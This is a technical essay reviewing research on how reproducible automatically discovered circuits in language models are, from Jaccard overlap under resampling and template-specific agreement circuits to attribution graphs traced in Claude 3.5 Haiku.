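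### How small changes alter the edge list

To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts, rank the edges by the absolute value of that average, and keep the top ones. They then prune any edge that isn't on a path from the model's input to its output.

Consider five edges of a model, scored on two samples of prompts, with a cutoff that keeps the top four. (The two heads also feed other components through weaker edges, which I leave out of the table.)

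| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP → output | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Input → head 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Input → head 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Head 1 → MLP | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Head 2 → MLP | 0.29 | 0.31 |

In sample 1 the last edge misses the cutoff. Head 2 then has no way to reach the output, so the pruning also removes "input → head 2", leaving a circuit that runs through head 1 alone. In sample 2 the same thing happens to head 1. No score moved by more than 0.02, yet the two circuits share only one edge out of five, a Jaccard index of 0.20. Both lists are misleading because each leaves out one of two heads that matter about equally.

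How far the averages move depends on how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by calculating exact scores one prompt at a time. They report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. For example, an edge that averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.06 has a coefficient of 3. Its average over 100 prompts is still uncertain by about 3 ÷ √100, or 30%, which can easily move it across a cutoff.

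On the indirect-object task, many exact scores varied a good deal between prompts. EAP's scores were generally smaller and had a smaller spread, but they varied consistently more relative to their size. Some of the instability therefore comes from the approximation, but the rest would remain even with exact scores.

### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on three tasks: greater-than, indirect objects, and subject-verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained further to follow instructions. The search began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more, up to 2,000, until a path connected the input to the output.

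They ran it on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard indices for these (0.561, 0.790 and 0.799) conceal a lot:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
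| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The perfect scores in the last row come from a circuit with a single edge. A one-edge circuit can't easily change by a small amount, so these scores are very weak evidence of stability. In the other rows, the highest bootstrap result is 0.69, below the suggested minimum of 0.8. Greater-than reaches 0.8 only once, with paraphrased prompts in the instruction-trained Llama.

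I would treat 0.8 as only a convention. The index is much more sensitive to changes in small circuits. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers it to 0.75, while the same swap in a 200-edge circuit leaves it at 0.99. Most of the circuits in this study had fewer than 35 edges. A result of 0.33 is far enough below 0.8 that the exact threshold doesn't matter.

The circuits also differed in how well they matched the full model. Méloux and colleagues measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions, on the same prompts they had used to find the circuit. In both Llamas, the error was about 20% for greater-than, however they varied the data, and between 74% and 80% for agreement. With errors that high, the agreement circuits explain little about the Llamas' predictions, whether or not they reproduce.

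### Why did plain resampling do worst?

This result is odd because one would expect the bootstrap to be the mildest of the three. It only reuses existing prompts, while paraphrasing changes their wording and generating a new dataset replaces them all.

The comparison between averages isn't quite fair, because the paraphrasing average leaves out agreement. Correcting for this makes the results more puzzling. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

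Duplicate prompts alone shouldn't produce a gap this large. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. But the search uses average scores, and the average of a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as the average of a fresh sample of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap.

A better explanation, at least for indirect objects, is that the prompts came from different sources. Méloux and colleagues took an existing dataset from one earlier paper and the program for generating new datasets from another. The circuit for the instruction-trained Llama had an error of 69% on the existing dataset before any resampling. The error was also 69% under the bootstrap, but only 22% on newly generated datasets. The search was already failing on the data that the bootstrap resampled. When no edges stand out clearly, it isn't surprising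 that the choice among them keeps changing.

This doesn't explain the greater-than result, because the errors were similar everywhere and the bootstrap still did worse. The generated datasets may have been larger or more uniform. Bootstrapping one of them and comparing it with fresh ones of the same size would test this. If the gap disappeared, the bootstrap would have been measuring a problem with one dataset. Until then, the 0.561 result is good evidence that these circuits can be unstable, but weak evidence that resampling disrupts them more than rewording does.

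### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also varied the method while keeping the data fixed. For the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama, they tried seven combinations of scoring formula, averaging rule and replacement value. They compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven, which had 28 edges.

The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086, for a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the typical 28-edge circuit. Size explains part of the difference, since a 10-edge circuit can't score above 10 ÷ 28, or 0.36, even if all its edges match. But with so few shared edges, it is mostly a different explanation. A 16-edge circuit scored 0.57 even though all its edges were in the larger circuit. Size accounts for that whole difference, and the 16-edge circuit is a shorter version of the same explanation. Anyone who reports a Jaccard index should therefore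 report the circuit sizes too.

The 10-edge circuit had an error of 20% and the 28-edge circuit 19%, so the error gives no reason to prefer either.

In a separate test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual patching with random noise added to the input. As they increased the noise, the circuits became less stable, but beyond a certain level they became more stable again and performed badly. A search can return the same poor circuit every time, so a high index alone isn't a reason to trust the circuit.

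### Reducing the noise with better scores

If some of the instability comes from the approximation, a better approximation should reduce it. Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. From about 10,000 prompts per task they drew four samples of 1,000, searched each for a circuit, and compared all six pairs of circuits at many sizes. They treated each template separately because different templates used different circuits.

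CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, though in some cases there may have been no gain. Wu and colleagues call the reduction in variance substantial, but they show it only as curves and give no overall figure. CEAP's circuits also weren't consistently more faithful. This is probably because CEAP scores an edge while the rest of the model behaves normally, whereas a faithfulness test freezes everything outside the circuit, which changes the activations.

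I'd still use CEAP over EAP-IG, since it takes about as much compute and I see no sign that it does worse. But it has not been shown to improve the results above. Wu and colleagues didn't test the Llama models or use the bootstrap, and they tested both methods under fairly easy conditions, with 1,000 prompts from a single template. The exact scores also vary between prompts, and no scoring formula can remove that variation.

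### Keeping only the edges that survive

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that the search is noisy and keep only the parts that it finds again and again. Their method works with any search:

1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset, deleting each prompt with a fixed probability.
2. Run the search on every subsample.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a set share of the resulting circuits, say 90%. Exclude it if it is absent from more than 90%.
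4. Leave all other edges undecided, and out of the circuit.

In return they can guarantee something about datasets that nobody has tried. Suppose the deletion probability is 99%, and someone changes 50 prompts by adding, removing or replacing them. The chance that a subsample contains none of the changed prompts is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In those cases the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The changes can therefore affect at most 39.5% of subsamples, and an edge that appeared in over 90% must still appear in more than half. In general, the number of changes the method can tolerate is

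*r = log(1.5 − required share) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down*

which gives 50 here. Since Anani and colleagues estimate the shares from 1,000 subsamples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

According to the theorem, a certified edge would be certified again on the changed dataset, but the proof shows only that it would keep a majority. An edge that fell from 91% to 52% would keep its majority but still drop out of the circuit as undecided. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of edits to one dataset, so it doesn't directly apply to a completely new one.

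Most of the evidence comes from image models. For the class "digital watch", the neurons that the method left undecided tended to respond to hands and wrists, which often appear in the photographs but aren't part of a watch. Removing such neurons made the circuits smaller and more accurate. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on different kinds of images, the certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones did.

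They also tried greater-than in GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying search. The certified circuit needed about 1% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy, and the ordinary one needed 4%. This is encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

- **The task is different.** The right answer was the very next year, for example 1800 after 1799, so a circuit for adding one would pass.
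- **The subsamples are tiny.** With 100 prompts and a 99% deletion probability, a subsample contains one prompt on average, and about 37% contain none. The result must depend on how the code handles an empty dataset.
- **The settings were favourable.** Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings and reported the best for each task.
- **The main test is missing.** They didn't check whether certified language circuits overlap more when the search is repeated on new data.

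The last of these would be easy to do and would say much more about reproducibility than accuracy does.

### Noise, or several right answers?

All these remedies assume that there is one circuit and that the search finds it imperfectly. But several circuits may fit equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. If two heads can each supply the start year to the later MLPs, a circuit with either head may reproduce the behaviour, and more data won't make either circuit the right one.

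Estimation noise shrinks as the sample grows, so a researcher can use ten times as many prompts and see whether the circuits converge. More data doesn't remove non-identifiability and can even hide it, because a fixed method given enough data will return the same circuit every time, although another would have passed the same tests. To find the alternatives, the researcher has to change the method, or ban some edges of the first circuit and search again.

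Méloux and colleagues saw a possible sign of non-identifiability in GPT-2 small. The overlaps between its circuits fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around one value, which suggested that the search was finding a few distinct solutions. The search procedure alone could also produce this pattern, because it adds edges until a path reaches the output, and a slight change in one score can decide whether it stops at 30 edges or continues. The two Llama circuits that share three edges and have almost the same error are stronger evidence of non-identifiability, although with an error of about 20%, both could be incomplete.

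For greater-than in GPT-2 small, the alternative circuits do seem to share a core. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits while varying many settings at once, and only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edge from MLP 10 to the output was in 92% of the circuits, and the edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10 was in 89%. Hanna and colleagues had identified MLPs 9 and 10 by hand as the two layers that favour later years.

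The attention heads were less consistent. The direct edge from head 9.1 to the output, which is in the hand-found circuit, appeared in only 52% of the automatically found circuits. The direct edge from head 9.9, a name mover in the indirect-object task, appeared in 84%, though head 9.9 isn't in the hand-found circuit. Patching that edge on its own, with exact scores and a large sample, would show whether Hanna and colleagues missed a head or the approximate searches share a mistake.

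## Subject-verb agreement: one task, several circuits

A larger sample or a better scoring formula can show which circuit a model uses for a task only if all the prompts engage the same circuit. Researchers usually assume they do, because the prompts are all examples of one task. Subject-verb agreement is a good test of this assumption because a single rule (find the subject and choose the verb form that matches it) covers sentences with very different structures.

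### Two groups of sentences in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. In "The book from the shelves", the verb has to match the first noun, "book". In "The teachers the parent", which might continue with "likes", it has to match the last noun, "parent". In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to match "senators", several words back.

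They took 1,000 sentences from different templates and found a separate circuit for each sentence:

1. Score every edge on that one sentence, using their CEAP formula.
2. Keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. The number is the same for every sentence, and large enough that faithfulness is on average within 0.2 of a perfect 1.
3. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The noise that comes from basing a circuit on one sentence can't explain the split, because it would have lowered the overlap within the groups too.

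The subject's position may be the reason. If the subject is the last word so far, its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. If the subject is further back, an attention head has to move that information forward. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but earlier work is consistent with it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) used a different method and also found two agreement mechanisms, with the sentence's structure determining which one a model used.

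Templates also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M and on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The indirect-object result for GPT-2 small is weaker evidence, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total, missed the 0.2 target.

### What this means for steering

Many researchers hope to control a model's behaviour by adjusting the circuit behind it. Wu and colleagues doubt that this can be reliable, because an adjustment that works on the templates a researcher tested may fail on others. They suggest measuring how much the circuits for different templates overlap, and trusting an adjustment more when the overlap is high.

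Two sentences whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13 illustrate the danger. For "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With only the sentence's own circuit responding, the right forms led by 7 points. With the circuit from the "senators" sentence instead, the wrong forms led by 22 points.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction doesn't follow from these numbers. In this kind of test, everything outside the circuit keeps its values from a partner sentence, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. The wrong forms would therefore score higher even if the circuit did nothing. Without the model's score on the partner sentence, we can't tell a harmful circuit from a useless one. Both would be bad for steering, but a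 harmful one would be much worse.

Redundancy could make circuits hard to find even within a single template. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports no circuit whose removal greatly impaired agreement, and suggests that several parts of the model may compute the subject's number independently. Disabling one of them would then change little.

### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

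A model with fewer connections might have to use the same circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on released models whose training had forced most of their weights to zero. These models write Python code, so the tasks were to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif".

Greater sparsity increased the overlap between templates. Cutting the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the average Jaccard index from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 for "else" and "elif". But the overlap between the two tasks also rose, by about as much as the overlap between quotation templates, so the sparser models may be using the same parts regardless of the task.

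The results look worse for sparsity if we compare models that predict text about equally well. The ordinary model had an overlap of 0.37 on quotation marks, while the closest sparse model had 0.31. On the other task, both had 0.39. Sparse training may make circuits smaller and easier to read, but these results show little sign that it unifies them.

### Why a stable average can hide two circuits

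These results seem to contradict those of Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits kept an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. However, that average doesn't include the agreement task, and their paraphrases may have changed the prompts less than the agreement templates do. A paraphrase can keep a sentence's structure, whereas the templates change which noun the verb must match.

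Averaging probably matters more. Méloux and colleagues built each circuit from scores averaged over a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues built one for each sentence. Suppose half the prompts rely on edge A and the other half on edge B, and each edge scores 0.8 where it matters and 0 elsewhere. Both edges average 0.4, so both enter the circuit even though no prompt uses both. A second dataset with the same mixture gives the same circuit, and so a perfect Jaccard index.

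Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this effect on purpose by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads something like "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on either task alone was nearly useless for the other:

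| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture was faithful to both tasks, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. But when Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG, the effect did not appear in two of nine mixtures.

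### Testing a circuit on another variant of its task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether single tasks also contain several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared variants that differed in one respect, such as active versus passive sentences or two people versus three. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and held back 200 prompts for testing. Agreement wasn't among their tasks, but the same test would work for it.

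To see whether variant A's circuit works on variant B, they measured two circuits on B's test prompts:

*shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit − faithfulness of A's circuit*

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. To estimate that variation, they redrew each test set twice with replacement, measured the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and each comparison used the higher of the two variants' floors.

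For example, one variant of the indirect-object task replaces names with labels such as "Person X". On these prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuit found for the variant scored 83% and the circuit found for ordinary names scored 56%. The 27-point gap is far above the floor of 4. On prompts with ordinary names, the variant's circuit scored 13 points below the ordinary-name circuit, so neither circuit transferred.

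They tested 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

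Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the overall result mostly reflects that task.

The one-way results are also hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two partly overlap. But one search may have found a better circuit than the other. In GPT-2 small, one circuit was found on active sentences that name the giver first. It scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 on them. The passive circuit also fell short on the active sentences, so this counts as a one-way transfer. However, both kinds of sentence could use the same mechanism, which the passive search recovered badly.

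Edge overlap barely distinguished pairs that transferred both ways (median Jaccard index 0.54) from one-way pairs (0.55). Two searches on separate halves of the same variant gave 0.58, so most variants' circuits differed from each other about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one variant.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and their median overlap was lower, at 0.45. The change from names to labels failed in all three models, so an accident is less likely. Repeating the search on new prompts from each variant would strengthen the case, because the noise floor reflects only variation in the test prompts.

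### Sorting the prompts before searching

If a model may use several mechanisms on one dataset, it makes sense to separate them before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and running an ordinary circuit search on each group. To form the groups, they list the edges that account for 99% of each prompt's total score, compress each list to 20 numbers, and apply a standard clustering algorithm.

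This separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs that had failed both ways, it put between 87% and 100% of the prompts in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. In four of those pairs, the circuits from the groups clearly covered different variants.

On the other pairs, though, the grouping was no more consistently informative than a random split of the prompts. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants in each single-task dataset, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know. The method is worth trying as a low-effort check for mixed datasets, but a dataset may still be mixed if the method finds no groups.

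### Consistent, necessary and uninformative

Two prompts can use the same components in different ways. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time and found clusters of circuits in which heads received systematically different signals. Across several languages, the components often stayed the same while the signals changed. A list of components could therefore look stable and still miss important differences in how the model uses them.

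Li and Subramani measured this stability on their six tasks, which included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of the model's heads and MLP layers. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They then calculated three quantities:

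*reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit*

*necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ normal accuracy*

*specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit*

The random components match the circuit in number and type, because removing that much of any model does some harm.

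Suppose a model normally gets 90% of additions right. Removing random components lowers its accuracy to 80%, removing the addition circuit lowers it to 20%, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 22% on average. Necessity is (80 − 20) ÷ 90, or 0.67, so the circuit matters for addition. But removing it lowers accuracy by 70 points, while removing another task's circuit lowers it by 68. The specificity gap is therefore only 2 points, which means the circuit is barely specific to addition.

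With EAP-IG, the circuits were very consistent (median reuse was 88.6%) and necessary for most of the tasks. But the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. Replacing the removed components' outputs with averages instead of zeros raised it to just 1.6 points.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP layers do general work, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a usable form, though they haven't examined what these layers do. Addition was a partial exception to this overlap. Removing the components in its circuit that were not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

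Circuits made of finer units had the opposite problem. Those made of single MLP neurons had a specificity gap of 29.4 points but a median reuse of only 3.9%, so they were specific to a task but did not describe most of its prompts. Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the features did little better than neurons.

The two studies counted different things, which helps explain why overlap is high between different *tasks* here but near zero between agreement templates. Li and Subramani counted whole components, and a model has a few hundred or about a thousand of those. Wu and colleagues counted edges, and the same components can be connected in many ways.

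High overlap between tasks can still be informative. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) interprets it as evidence that a model reuses general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani object that a shared component may just be one that every task needs. The objection is fair, but the earlier study found that two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads, while the parts shared by all six tasks here were mostly MLP layers. Removing the shared heads and testing the model on unrelated tasks would show which interpretation is right.

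### A formal definition of circuit stability

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) offers a definition that makes it possible to test whether a model that uses different circuits for parts of one task also does the task worse. The definition starts with a "soft circuit", *c*, which lists the average causal score of every edge, with no cut-off.

The next step is to divide the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and calculate a soft circuit for each. Sun compares two soft circuits using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they rank all the edges in the same order. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their soft circuits have a correlation of at least α.

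A task can be divided in several ways, so the full definition uses the worst of them. A model is ε-circuit stable if

*min over divisions S of E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε*

Here *s* and *s′* are two subtasks drawn at random from a division, with common subtasks drawn more often, *K* is the correlation between their soft circuits, and E is the average over draws. (Sun writes an infimum, which is the same as a minimum when there are finitely many divisions.)

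Because the draws are independent, both can pick the same subtask, whose circuit has a correlation of 1 with itself. With two equally common subtasks whose circuits correlate at 0.4, the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. Stability can therefore look high when there are few subtasks or one is very common, so it helps to look at the separate correlations too.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. At α = 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Problems fell into different families depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model also did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

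Boolean expressions show why more stability isn't always better. Adding parentheses to one that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, so a good model should treat both versions alike. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used significantly different circuits for them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added the parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these, but its performance held steady.

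In a third study, Sun found that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step about sports statements made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate. Sun divided the statements at random, so the study measures how much circuits vary between samples, as the resampling tests on greater-than did, rather than between different kinds of problem.

These correlations come from one or two models per task, and none shows that unstable circuits *cause* errors. The rank correlation also gives the thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as the few important ones. And different edges can carry out the same algorithm. Sun accepts this point but argues that a model with duplicate mechanisms should still generalise less well, because it needs a longer description. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about agreement, but it is less convincing if one circuit has to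 fetch a distant subject and the other doesn't, because the two then do different jobs.

### Choosing the prompts

A researcher studying agreement should first choose a narrow kind of sentence and define it exactly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) is a good example. It studies sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, using pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It then tests the circuits on sentences where nothing separates the subject from the verb and on sentences with two kinds of relative clause. If the circuits failed one of these tests, the claim would cover fewer kinds of sentence but would still hold for the original kind.

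Anyone who wants a circuit for agreement in general should search each template separately before pooling the prompts. If each template's circuit also works on the other templates, pooling is reasonable. If not, the pooled circuit may be a mixture that doesn't describe well how the model handles any sentence. Removing circuits for a few unrelated tasks also helps, since a component that all of them need isn't specific to agreement.

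Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would suit the model better than our grammatical categories do, but it risks circularity, because any circuit will explain all the remaining prompts if the researcher drops those that don't fit. The researcher should therefore find a rule that assigns prompts to circuits by their wording alone, such as whether the subject is the last word, and test it on new sentences. For a deployed model, those sentences should come from ordinary text.

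## Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku: attribution graphs and their replication

The circuits for indirect objects, greater-than and agreement came from open-weight models, and most of them describe behavior across many prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces a model's computation on one prompt at a time, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the results for Haiku.

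The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from similar sentences in its training data. Both routes give the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

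### Replacing the MLP layers

To avoid working with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features in place of neurons. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs activations, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the layer's computation.

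An ordinary transcoder imitates a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

*features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder for layer k × residual stream at layer k)*

*predicted MLP output at layer m = sum over layers k up to m of (decoder from k to m × features at layer k)*

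JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. A feature's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vectors determine what it writes to each layer.

Training minimises this loss:

*loss = squared error of the predictions + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × decoder length × activation)*

The second term penalizes active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active at once. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

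The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues took most of their other measurements on a small 18-layer research model, where a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%. Most of the published scores therefore come from a model that was easier to reconstruct than Haiku.

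### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out any that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. But a replacement that disagrees with the original this often can't explain what the original did on a particular prompt.

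They therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and save its attention patterns and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps. Treat these as fixed from now on.
2. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions.
3. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction. Each of these differences is an error node.

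The result reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features missed, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Researchers can't interpret an error node or trace it further back, but the error nodes show how much the features missed. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what led to the refusal.

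Fixing the attention patterns also has a cost, since the method can't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Computing an edge

With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

*edge = source activation × sum over layers of (source decoder vector × Jacobian × target encoder vector)*

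The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a change at one layer and token position affects another. It includes every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, but not routes through other features, which have their own edges.

Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and its decoder vector at one layer is (0.4, 0.2). An attention head passes on half of this vector, (0.2, 0.1), to the position where the target reads. If the target's encoder vector is (1, 2), the dot product is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, and the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so if the target's total were 1.5, this source would be the main reason it became active.

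An attribution graph contains all these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the "Texas" features supply 60% of the input to the "say Austin" features, and those supply 50% of the input to the "Austin" logit, the path has a strength of 0.30. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. With *A* as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

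*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

where *A* covers paths of one step, *A²* covers paths of two steps, and so on.

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains in the graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The researchers describe the thresholds as arbitrary. For a prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a looser threshold left 236.

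Researchers then label the surviving features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped the three because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

Researchers have to do some grouping because the features are often narrower than the concepts they care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also left readers to judge whether the groups are sensible, so it isn't known how often two analysts would simplify the same graph the same way.

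### Swapping Texas for California

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps, though a shortcut operates alongside them.

They tested this in Haiku itself, first by suppressing one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

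To swap the intermediate step, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but some needed stronger activation when the replacement wasn't a US state.

The swap is much better evidence than the suppression of "Texas" by "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues point out that their intervention method nearly forces direct effects between features to match the graph, so only the knock-on effects test the graph. Nothing forced the output to become "Sacramento", and a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain the change, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

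But the swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. The researchers often had to push features well beyond their usual values to change an output, and they typically chose the layer where the intervention had the most effect. A route that can determine the answer under these conditions may contribute less when the model runs without intervention.

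### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, since "satisfying" has no fixed definition. The cases they published were successes, so the Dallas case shows that Haiku can reason in two steps, but not that it usually does.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain:

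- **Completeness** is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, with more weight for influential nodes.
- **The replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

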